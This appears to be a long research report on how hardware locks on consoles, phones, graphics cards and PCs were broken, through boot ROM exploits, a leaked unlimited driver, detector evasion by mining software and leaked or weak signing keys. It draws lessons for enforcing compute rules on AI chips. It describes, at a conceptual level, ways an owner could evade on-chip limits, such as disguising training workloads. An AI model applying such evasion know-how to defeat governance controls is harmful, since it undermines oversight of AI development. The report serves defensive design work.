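Nvidia gave the Tegra X1 fuses that hold small patches, called ipatches, for the ROM code. But Temkin explains that before sale, the factory burns another fuse that blocks access to them, so nobody could add an ipatch to a console after it was sold. Such a block makes sense because an attacker who could write ipatches might use one to remove the signature check.

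Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported in July, less than three months after the leak, that the hacker SciresM knew of new consoles on sale that resisted the attack. He suspected that Nintendo had added ipatches in the factory. Nintendo was also preparing a revised version of the hardware. PC Perspective (2018) reported that Nintendo could not apply the factory fix to the tens of millions of consoles already sold.

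Nintendo could still act against those consoles through its online service, and according to Game Developer, it permanently banned those with pirated software. A ban penalizes owners who want to play online but has no effect on a console that stays offline.

Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, found a better remedy. It released an update that permanently disabled recovery mode, even if the customer later went back to older software (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code was still in the ROM, but nobody could reach it. Cisco's customers had good reason to install the update, but an owner who wanted to use the flaw would decline it. A manufacturer of AI chips could avoid relying on the owner by disabling cable-based recovery before sale, though it would then have to replace some units with damaged firmware.

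NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) stated that the flaw did not affect its graphics processors or the Tegra X2 and later mobile chips. Katze later found a different permanent flaw in the Tegra X2, as described in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*. Katze attacked Magic Leap's first headset because, in mid-2024, the company was shutting down the servers needed to activate it, which would leave the headsets nearly useless. Katze first exploited the updatable boot code, then used glitching to copy the boot ROM, and found the flaw in the copy. It is in the USB recovery mode of every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers.

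Glitching one device thus made possible a scalable attack on every device of the same model. The motive is also relevant to AI chips, because a headset that stops working without the maker's server resembles an accelerator that stops working without a licence.

### checkm8

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) listed the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and several iPads and iPods as affected, and estimated the total at hundreds of millions of devices. The oldest of these chips had been on sale for more than eight years and the newest for about two.

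The error was a "use after free". The ROM's USB code freed a piece of memory when a transfer ended, but later went on using the old address. By then an attacker could have arranged for something else to be there. This mistake was different from Nvidia's but had much the same result: the attacker's code ran inside the boot ROM before the phone had checked any firmware. Others soon built on checkm8 to switch off the signature check, so that the phone would start altered firmware.

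Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold. The A12 chip, which it had introduced a year earlier, did not have the flaw, so new models were safe from checkm8.

The exploit had limits, some of which early reports missed. Malwarebytes corrected *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) within hours to explain that "permanent" referred to the bug and that checkm8 did not alter the ROM. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, noted that an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer and put it into a special recovery mode, and that the exploit did not outlast a restart. When the phone restarts, the unchanged ROM checks the next piece of code as usual. If that code has been altered, the phone will not run it unless someone connects the cable and runs the exploit again. Jailbreakers call an exploit that must be rerun in this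 way "tethered".

These limits protect a phone's user quite well. A spy can't use checkm8 over the internet, and a user who suspects that someone has tampered with the phone can clear the exploit by restarting it. The limits would do very little to protect an on-chip rule, because the owner has physical access to the chip and can leave a small computer attached to each board to repeat the exploit at every start.

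### The Secure Enclave

A thief who used checkm8 on a locked phone still could not read most of its data. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* notes that stealing the data would also require the user's PIN. On most affected models, the PIN is needed because of the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that Apple introduced with the iPhone 5S in 2013. It has its own boot ROM and holds a secret number, unique to the phone, that the main processor cannot read.

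The phone encrypts the user's data with keys that depend on both the passcode and this secret number. An attacker who controls the main processor has the encrypted data but not the secret, so they have to submit each passcode guess to the Enclave and cannot move the guessing to a faster computer. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, they could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours, so the Enclave also imposes growing delays after wrong guesses. Checkm8 gives no control over those delays.

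Forensic products, which extract data from phones for the police and other clients, show where this protection begins. According to B2B Cyber Security's *iOS Extraction Toolkit 8 to extract iPhone and iPad*, the Russian company Elcomsoft could recover passcodes on Apple's older 32-bit devices, but on 64-bit devices it needed the passcode to be known or blank. The Secure Enclave is the likely reason for the difference, because the iPhone 5S was both the first 64-bit iPhone and the first with an Enclave, though other things changed in the same generation.

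The protection did not last for all of these phones. 9to5Mac reported that Cellebrite, another forensic company, could unlock models up to the iPhone X running any version of Apple's software. It attributed this to two permanent flaws, checkm8 and a second one in the Secure Enclave. The separate processor was valuable because it forced attackers to find another flaw, but its own boot chain could also fail. On the iPhone 12 and later, a further component counts wrong passcode guesses and allows only ten.

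An AI chip would gain less from the same arrangement. The Enclave can protect data because the data is unreadable without its help, but it cannot stop a compromised main processor from running forbidden programs. An accelerator doesn't need a secret to multiply numbers, so a security processor could enforce a licence only if the accelerator depended on it for some necessary part of the work, as in Petrie's proposal for off-switches scattered across the chip.

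### How iPhone jailbreaks became rare

Soon after the iPhone launched in 2007, owners began to jailbreak it, removing Apple's restrictions on what it could run. Boot ROM exploits made this especially easy. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) describes how limera1n, an exploit from 2010, let a phone load unsigned firmware the same way it loaded Apple's own. An owner could alter the whole system and install the result with iTunes, the program normally used to restore an iPhone.

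The next public exploit of this kind, checkm8, came nine years later. In the meantime, jailbreakers had to rely mainly on bugs in the operating system, which Apple could fix in its next update. Apple also added more layers of defence, so a jailbreak, once a routine download, increasingly required a chain of several flaws that might work for only a few weeks.

The most recent example is a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro, which researchers from the security company Calif showed at a conference in Paris on 16 October 2026. It defeated a hardware defence that Apple had introduced the year before to protect against memory errors, and unlike a checkm8 jailbreak, it survived a restart. A week later Calif jailbroke another new model on the day it went on sale. Apple fixed most of the flaws on 26 October, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026),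 and Calif has not published the technical details.

A technically stronger attack than checkm8 was much easier for Apple to deal with because the faults were in code it could replace. This favours keeping the boot ROM of a rule-enforcing chip as small as possible and putting everything else in firmware that the maker can update, provided that something makes the owner install the updates.

Boot ROM flaws are probably more common than the public record suggests. A company that sells phone unlocking can profit from a flaw only while its competitors and Apple don't know about it, and Team-Xecuter had a similar reason to keep its Switch exploit secret. Buyers and sellers seldom disclose the prices of boot ROM flaws.

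### Newer iPhones and the Switch 2

A third major iPhone flaw became public on 18 June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that the security firm Paradigm Shift had published usbliter8, an exploit for the chips in the iPhone XS, XR and 11. Some Apple Watches have the same flaw. Apple had removed the checkm8 bug from the A12, but the chip shipped with this other permanent flaw, which went unpublished for nearly eight years.

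Usbliter8 exploits a hardware bug and a configuration mistake. The circuit that handles USB can write directly to memory, and when it receives packets shorter than the standard allows, its write position moves backwards through memory (The Hacker News, 2026). A second circuit should confine these writes to a permitted area, but on the A12 and A13, the boot ROM left it in a mode that allowed every write.

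The A11 avoids the problem because its USB code resets the position after every packet. On the A14 and later chips, the second circuit appears to be switched on properly, and Paradigm Shift considers the bug unexploitable there. One correct setting made a hardware bug harmless, which is a good argument for overlapping defences in a boot ROM, since its code can't be changed after the chip is made.

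An ordinary computer cannot send the malformed packets, so the attacker also needs a hobbyist microcontroller board, which costs a few dollars. The first version of the exploit offered fewer functions than checkm8. Within four weeks, Elcomsoft published a modified version for the A12 that disabled the signature check and worked with existing tools. TechSpot notes that every iPhone from the 4S to the 11 now has a permanent flaw in its boot code. Apple still issues updates for the iPhone 11.

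As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a boot ROM flaw in the A14 or any later iPhone chip. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since the A14 has been on sale for only six years and the flaws in the A5 and the A12 took longer than that to come out. If an AI chip's secure boot went unbroken for seven or eight years, that would cover much of the chip's useful life in frontier training. But a designer can't count on this, since the Switch's flaw came out after 14 months and the iPhone X's after about two years.

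The Switch 2, which Nintendo launched in June 2025, has so far resisted hacking better than its predecessor. In October 2026 the developer Sammy Hajhamid published the console's first known jailbreak, which works through SmileBASIC 4, an app for writing simple games. KultureGeek's *La Nintendo Switch 2 a été jailbreakée pour la première fois* (2026) reports that the jailbreak does not give full control of the system's kernel, disappears at a restart and has not been shown to run pirated games. It doesn't involve the boot ROM, so Nintendo can respond with an update. The app is already gone from Nintendo's online shop, according to mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026).

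Hajhamid used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to search for flaws and develop the exploit. The test rig consisted of two consoles, remote controls and a mechanical switch that restarted the consoles so the agent could make repeated attempts. Apple's defenders benefit from the same tools, and the notes to its October update credit Anthropic with three fixes and OpenAI with four. AI agents can also help a manufacturer find boot ROM mistakes before it makes a chip, but if they find one after the chip is on sale, the manufacturer can't fix the units already sold, and attackers can still exploit them.

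## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 and 2022

The locks on consoles and phones control which software a device runs. In February 2021 Nvidia tried something closer to a compute rule when it limited how fast a graphics card could do one calculation. Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, earned coins by having graphics cards repeat this calculation as often as possible. They measured a card's speed, or hash rate, in megahashes (millions of repetitions) per second (MH/s).

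Graphics cards were scarce at the time, partly because miners bought so many. *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* (Knight) cites an estimate that one RTX 3070 could earn a miner more than $180 a month. On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software on the host computer through which programs use the card, would detect the mining algorithm and slow it down. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners. According to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021), these sold at higher prices and would not flood the second-hand market for gaming cards when the mining boom ended.

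Nvidia first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It later said more carefully, in a statement printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware prevented users from removing it. Nvidia did not explain the handshake in detail, but the handshake relied on signature checks for both the driver and the firmware. Editing the detector out of the driver would have invalidated the driver's signature. The card went on sale on 25 February for $329.

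### A signed driver without the limit

Miners soon claimed to have cracked the limiter, but the early claims had no substance, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). The first confirmed bypass came in mid-March, less than three weeks after the launch. It needed only driver 470.05, which Nvidia had released to developers and Windows testers the week before, although early reports said it required a modified driver and firmware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* reported that one user reached 46 MH/s, close to the card's full rate of about 50 MH/s, without changing the driver or the firmware.

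Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but miners already had copies. Nobody had forged or broken a signature. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that this was a legitimate Nvidia driver, so the card accepted it, and that the driver had no expiry date. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so miners had no unrestricted version to go back to until Nvidia released this one.

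Some of the limiter still worked. The driver checked the width of the connection between the card and the computer's main board, so it still limited the usual mining rigs, which connect many cards to one board through narrow riser cables. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* explained that running several cards at full speed required a board with enough slots and a dummy display plug for each card. The driver also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. These were minor obstacles for a small miner, however. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day, which would repay the list price in 66 days.

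The mistake would have mattered much less if Nvidia had restricted the development driver to its own test cards. OpenTitan's scheme can restrict firmware in this way.

### The revised cards

Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 in mid-May 2021. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, under the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Nvidia left out the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 price already made it a poor investment for miners.

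The firmware on the three newly limited models rejected any driver older than version 466.71, so owners could not use drivers from before the limit existed. This was a form of rollback protection, but comparing version numbers would not have blocked 470.05, the driver that had caused the trouble, because its number is higher. Some other check presumably blocked it, since owners of the revised cards were still looking for a bypass months later.

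Like Nintendo's factory fix for the Switch, the revision did not change units already sold. Owners of the first RTX 3060 cards could keep using the March driver, and Nvidia had sold the other three models without any mining limit since late 2020.

### Partial workarounds, a fake and a ransom demand

Miners found a partial way around the revised limiter after about three months. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner began running cards at up to 70 per cent of their full Ethereum rate, above the 50 per cent that Nvidia allowed. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* reported that one user's rate rose from 30 to 40.5 MH/s in a test. Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, noted that the program ran on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest ordinary drivers, and its developer recommended 68 per cent as the most stable setting.

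These details suggest that NBMiner mined without fully triggering the detector. It did not need altered firmware or an unusual driver, and removing the limiter should have allowed more than 70 per cent of the card's full mining speed. Other miners used the whole card by mining two currencies at once, which also left the limiter in place.

Nvidia seems to have responded with newer drivers, which by February 2022 had pushed an RTX 3080 Ti back down to around 60 MH/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*. The same article described a forthcoming tool, the "LHR v2 Unlocker", whose developer claimed to restore full speed with modified firmware and drivers. This would have required bypassing Nvidia's signature checks. It was the one widely reported tool that supposedly replaced the cards' firmware, but it was a fake. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's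 RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke* confirmed in an update that the installer contained malware, and the tool's download page disappeared.

Around the same time, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish hardware files unless Nvidia issued a firmware update that removed the limiter from every RTX 30 card, according to the security company Sophos. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees. It then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* reported that the group gave Nvidia until Friday.

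TechPowerUp reported that Lapsus$ also claimed to have a complete bypass for sale, but no confirmed release followed. The stolen data included the firmware's source code, which a skilled programmer could use to write a version without the limit. The cards would still have rejected that version unless Nvidia had signed it. This may be why the group asked Nvidia to issue the update, although it may also have wanted publicity. The group stole certificates for signing Windows software, but nobody has shown that it had the key for signing the cards' firmware.

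If Nvidia had given in, every card would have accepted the new firmware as genuine. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve any change, which would guard an on-chip rule against this kind of pressure on one company.

### The full bypass

In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full Ethereum speed on most of the limited cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 MH/s, compared with 85 to 88 in earlier tests. Results on other cards were less certain, and a couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. NiceHash's version ran only on Windows, but NBMiner released one for Linux around the same time. The first NiceHash release did not work on two newer models with a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash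 Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that a later release restored 90 per cent of their speed.

NiceHash did not disclose its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from blocking it, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. Indirect evidence suggests that the limiter was most likely still running but no longer recognised Ethereum mining. The software required no hardware changes, and the later release needed one of Nvidia's own recent drivers. According to KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, the software lifted the limit only for Ethereum's algorithm, and limits on other mining algorithms stayed in force. Those limits should have gone too if NiceHash had replaced the driver or firmware with a version that had no limiter.

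The mining programs may instead have altered the driver in memory after it passed its signature check. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* suggests that the programs needed privileged accounts on the host computer, which might have let them do this. Altering the driver would interfere with the rule more directly than fooling the detector, but it still wouldn't require breaking the signature on the card's firmware.

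In 2023 TechPowerUp reported on two hobbyist tools that together let owners bypass the signature check and install almost any firmware on Nvidia's gaming cards up to the RTX 20 series. On newer cards, including the limited RTX 30 models, the tools could only install firmware that Nvidia had approved for a different card. Nobody is publicly known to have broken the firmware signature on the limited cards, even though miners restored those cards to full speed.

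Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and in October Nvidia deliberately removed the limit by releasing new signed drivers. Nvidia's own signed software had removed it once before, but unintentionally. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports a test in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate on a related currency from 75 to over 103 MH/s.

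The limiter had some success. The revised version kept miners below full speed for about a year, and the full bypass came only about four months before Ethereum mining ended. It is harder to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers, because mining was becoming less profitable anyway. Tom's Hardware calculated in February 2022 that even an unrestricted RTX 3080 Ti would earn about $3.50 a day and take nearly 500 days to pay for itself.

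### Breaking a lock and avoiding a rule

A rule against a particular kind of computation works only if every approved software version that the chip accepts contains the rule and the rule's detector recognises the forbidden work. A signature check cannot establish either condition. Nvidia's driver of March 2021 did not contain the full rule, and the later tools probably defeated the detector.

A manufacturer can prevent the first of these failures by controlling its releases more strictly, tying development versions to particular chips and blocking old versions with a counter. These measures don't help when an owner has learned to disguise the work. The manufacturer then has to improve the detector and get owners to install the new version. Nvidia's later drivers apparently undid much of NBMiner's gain, but miners didn't have to install them, because the cards accepted any driver from 466.71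 onwards. The improved detector would therefore have reached gamers before miners, since gamers need new drivers for new games and a miner whose program already works has little reason to update.

Attestation wouldn't expose a disguised workload either, because the chip would truthfully report that it was running the approved firmware.

A rule that counts all of a chip's work, as Petrie's licences do, does not need to detect which kind of work the chip is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists energy as another quantity that such a licence could count.

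### Differences from data-centre chips

Ethereum mining was unusually easy for Nvidia to detect. Smith describes it as a very distinct workload, limited by memory speed and made up almost entirely of random reads and writes. He did not see the limiter slow anything else. Miners also had to produce results that the Ethereum network would accept, so they could not switch to a different calculation that was easier to hide. AI developers have far more freedom, because they can change the model, spread the training over more chips or mix it with other work.

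Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise AI training from readings such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. These results also assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. The classifier is accurate enough to help an inspector who can follow up on suspicious cases, but a rule that acts automatically would miss many disguised runs.

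Slowing the chip down is easier than detecting when to do so. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory, which cut AI performance by up to 80 per cent in simulations. They treat detection as a separate research problem, and their design would work with any detector or with a signed command from an outside authority.

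The mining detector in Nvidia's limiter was part of a driver on the owner's computer, where the owner could run other software with high privileges. A data-centre rule enforced entirely in the chip's firmware would be harder for the owner to tamper with, although its detector could still be fooled.

The financial incentive to attack a limiter on AI chips would be much larger. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes pending exports of more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth over $16 billion, to Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That is roughly $12,300 per chip, about 37 times the price of an RTX 3060. If a limiter halved a chip's usefulness, and usefulness were proportional to price, removing the limiter would be worth about $165 on the RTX 3060 and $6,150 on the H20. A bypass that took $5,000 of laboratory work per chip would therefore lose money for a miner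 but could be profitable for a data centre.

A few large companies are also easier to supervise than thousands of anonymous miners. A chipmaker can write inspections into their contracts or withhold technical support. It loses this leverage when buyers get chips from smugglers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling to China has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls.

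The people who attacked the mining limiter wanted as many users as possible, so they published their tools. Nvidia could download each one, study it and change the next driver. If a covert project kept its bypass secret, a chipmaker could not study it and might not learn for years that its rule had stopped working.

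## Leaked signing keys and faulty signature checks, 2022 to 2026

The thieves who broke into Nvidia's network in 2022 apparently did not get the key that signs its graphics cards' firmware, but other companies' signing keys have leaked. A thief with a private signing key can sign any firmware, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it, as happened with the PlayStation 3. A decryption key only lets its holder read encrypted firmware and look for bugs in it, because the chip still rejects altered firmware. A verification key is normally of no use to a thief. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from server processors. An owner with one of these keys can lie about what firmware a chip is running but can't use the key to change that firmware.

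### Nvidia's Windows certificates

The data Lapsus$ leaked included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its Windows drivers and programs. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired long before the theft. But Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reported on 5 March that at least two programs that Nvidia had not written already carried its signature.

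The older certificate was the more dangerous one. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* explains that in 2015 Microsoft chose to keep accepting drivers with certificates from before 29 July of that year, so that old devices would still work. The certificate is now revoked. But Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* points out that revocation happens only after someone notices malware with the signature and alerts Microsoft. A covert project would produce no malware samples for anyone to report, so its use of a leaked certificate would not trigger revocation in this way.

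### Boot Guard keys from Lenovo, MSI and Clevo

The more serious leaks involved Intel's Boot Guard, which uses two keys in turn. The computer maker's main key, whose hash is in the fuses, verifies a small file containing the hash of a second key. The second key then verifies another file containing the hash of the first block of start-up firmware. Someone with both private keys can alter the firmware and sign new versions of both files to match, and the PC will start the altered firmware as if it were genuine.

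In October 2022 a GitHub user published six gigabytes of firmware code for Lenovo computers, and nobody knows whether this was an accident or an attack. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports five private Boot Guard keys in the code. Those keys and a key for sensor firmware together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

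The following spring a ransomware group called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI. MSI refused to pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, and the group began to publish the data. It contained four Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI devices and 27 keys for signing firmware updates for 57 products. (A July 2023 post by Binarly, the firmware-security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, gave 166 devices, but the company's earlier and later counts were both 116.) The data also contained a key that can open debugging access to some machines over USB. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) found this key on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers, though the key may be left over from development, in which case finished hardware should reject it.

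Intel told BleepingComputer that computer makers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel's own signing keys. One key from the Lenovo leak was in use on both Intel and Supermicro machines, so the leak exposed the products of several companies. Because the key was shared, Binarly had some doubts about Intel's statement and suspected that Intel had generated keys for other companies.

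The third leak came from a firmware update package for Clevo laptops, not from a theft. In early 2025 Binarly learned that the package contained two unencrypted Boot Guard private keys. It found the same keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website. Binarly compared the images there with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code. This is reassuring for customers who fear malware, but neither the advice nor the finding helps stop an owner who wants to alter the firmware.

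### Test keys in finished products

After Boot Guard, PCs run another check, called Secure Boot in the industry's UEFI standard, in which the start-up firmware verifies the program that loads the operating system. Whoever holds the private half of the Platform Key, the top key in this scheme, can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software.

American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes start-up firmware for many computer makers, supplies a sample Platform Key for testing and expects each maker to replace it. Many makers didn't, even though the key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* identified 22 such test keys in almost 900 device models, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

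A test key is already a poor choice because so many companies have access to it. In January 2023 somebody, apparently an employee of a contract manufacturer, published one of the private keys on GitHub. The file was encrypted, but with a four-character password. There are only about 78 million such passwords made from the usual letters, digits and symbols, so password-cracking software can try them all. The file stayed online for around six months.

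None of the companies involved had an automatic safeguard that would have caught the mistake, although a search for the words "DO NOT TRUST" before release would have caught it. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) includes a statement from Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, that every independent firmware supplier has at some point had a customer forget to replace test keys.

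The Platform Key is in rewritable memory, so computer makers could replace it through an update, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool to do this. In an October 2025 version of their talk, Matrosov and Pagani reported almost no affected firmware among that year's releases. But of the 13,125 firmware images that users had submitted to Binarly's free checking service, 1,380 (10.5 per cent) contained an untrusted key. Intel said it no longer supported its affected products, so their owners could not expect an update from the company.

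A similar case at Supermicro might be harder to fix. Binarly found that part of the management chip's firmware on some Supermicro servers was signed with a key labelled as a test key, and suspected that the matching verification key was in write-once memory. Supermicro said that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as closely as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but disputed that it was equally well protected. The test key was still in use in May 2025.

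### AMD's weak check

A signature check can also fail even if the signing key stays secret. AMD's processors use microcode, internal firmware that defines how they carry out individual instructions. AMD can correct errors in microcode with patches, and a processor should load a patch only if AMD has signed it. On 25 September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could make its processors accept patches the researchers had written.

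*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanation. AMD signs only a file's hash, so the signature is also valid for any other file with the same hash, and nobody should be able to construct such a file. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, a method designed for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC uses the key to mix the file's blocks, one at a time, into a running value. Anyone who knows the key can compute that value at each step and choose a block that cancels the effect of an earlier change.

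A made-up hash with small numbers shows the problem. It starts at 0. For each number in the file, it adds the number to the current value, multiplies the sum by a secret key of 3, and keeps the last digit.

- For the file 4, 2, 5, the running value is 2, then 2, then 1, so the hash is 1.
- An attacker wants the file to begin with 7, which makes the first running value 1 instead of 2. To compensate, the attacker raises the next number from 2 to 3. The running value returns to 2, and the last number again gives 1.

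The files (4, 2, 5) and (7, 3, 5) therefore have the same hash, so a signature for one is also valid for the other. Someone without the key would not know what correction to make. Proper hash functions have no key, and nobody knows a practical way to compute such a correction for a good hash function.

Every processor has to compute the hash, so each one contained the CMAC key. Google's team found that the key in an old first-generation AMD Zen processor was an example from a publication by NIST, the American standards agency. AMD had used it up to at least the fourth generation. That was careless, but a randomly chosen key would also have failed once somebody read it out of a single chip, a weakness the original Xbox shared.

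The processors used CMAC both to check AMD's public key and to hash the patch. Google broke both steps by creating new public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's and a patch that matched the signature on a genuine one. In one demonstration, a patch made the instruction that should produce random numbers always return 4.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, and a loaded patch disappears at the next restart, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*. The machine's owner would already have those rights and could reload the patch after each restart. AMD was mainly concerned that malicious microcode could undo the encryption that prevents companies running cloud servers from reading their customers' virtual machines. According to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), AMD had received no reports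 of real attacks.

AMD repaired processors it had already sold, even though the faulty patch loader was in ROM. A separate security processor on the same chip now installs a corrected check that uses a secure hash before the main processor can load any patch. AMD gave its customers the fix on 17 December 2024. The computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on its website by mistake before Google announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. AMD added its fifth Zen generation to the list of affected products in April 2025.

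The repair reached users slowly because each computer's manufacturer had to supply it as an update to the start-up firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), named after Google's label for the flaw, still said in April 2026 that an operating-system update alone could not fix it. A computer with old start-up firmware cannot load AMD's newer microcode because its processor does not support the new signature format. AMD lets such a computer use the last compatible version, from October 2025.

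### The PlayStation 5 keys

On 31 December 2025, hackers published keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), a blog post that much of the press coverage drew on, said that "the hardware root of trust" had leaked. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, wrote that the console had "essentially been cracked".

Fail0verflow, the group that had obtained the PlayStation 3's signing keys, announced in 2021 that it had "all (symmetric) PS5 root keys", as quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone*. It did not publish the keys. With symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2022) explains that these keys only keep the firmware confidential and that the signing key was not exposed.

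The keys that appeared four years later seem to be of this kind too. One hacker warned at the time that they were not enough to take over a console, since an attacker would still need data from the chip's fuses or a bug in the ROM. Maruccia, in *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild*, instead describes them as keys that verify the boot loader's signature. If that were right, and they were ordinary public keys, they would be even less useful to an attacker. There is no sign that Sony's signing key has leaked. The phrase "root key" probably added to the confusion, because on the PlayStation 3 it meant the key that signs code.

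The leak is "unpatchable" in the narrow sense that Sony can't change keys inside finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, which reports this, also says that the leak does not amount to a jailbreak. But Sony has permanently lost some secrecy. Keysight estimates that the console's firmware has about 50 million lines of code and that one security flaw per thousand lines is a reasonable guess. That would make 50,000 flaws, of which only a few may be exploitable, but people who can read the code will find those sooner.

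By the autumn of 2026, hackers could jailbreak most versions of the PS5's software. *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (Connor, 2026) reports that a jailbreak called Relapse works on firmware from 7.00 to 13.60. On 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) described a video of an apparent kernel flaw in the newest version. The published keys may have helped somebody find these flaws. But because Relapse depends on the firmware version, it almost certainly uses a bug in software that Sony can update, whereas a break of the boot ROM would work regardless of the firmware version.

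The maker of an AI chip should expect outsiders to read its firmware eventually. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their code from the start, which doesn't weaken their security as long as the signature check is sound.

### Why a leaked key stays useful

A computer maker cannot revoke a leaked Boot Guard key on machines it has already sold, because the key's hash is in their fuses. Matrosov and Pagani found that the share of new firmware relying on leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, after the Lenovo and MSI leaks, but some firmware released in 2025 still relied on them. The makers kept signing with the leaked keys because the older computers accept only those keys.

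Chips with several key slots can switch to another key, but the manufacturer must first sign new firmware with the new key, then get every customer to install it, and only then set the chips to reject the old key. A chip that rejects the old key before it has the new firmware won't start. Until the last step is complete, firmware that the thief signed with the old key still works. If a manufacturer revokes a key on 100,000 accelerators and one per cent have missed the update, it disables 1,000 chips that belong to lawful customers, worth about $12 million at the H20's price.

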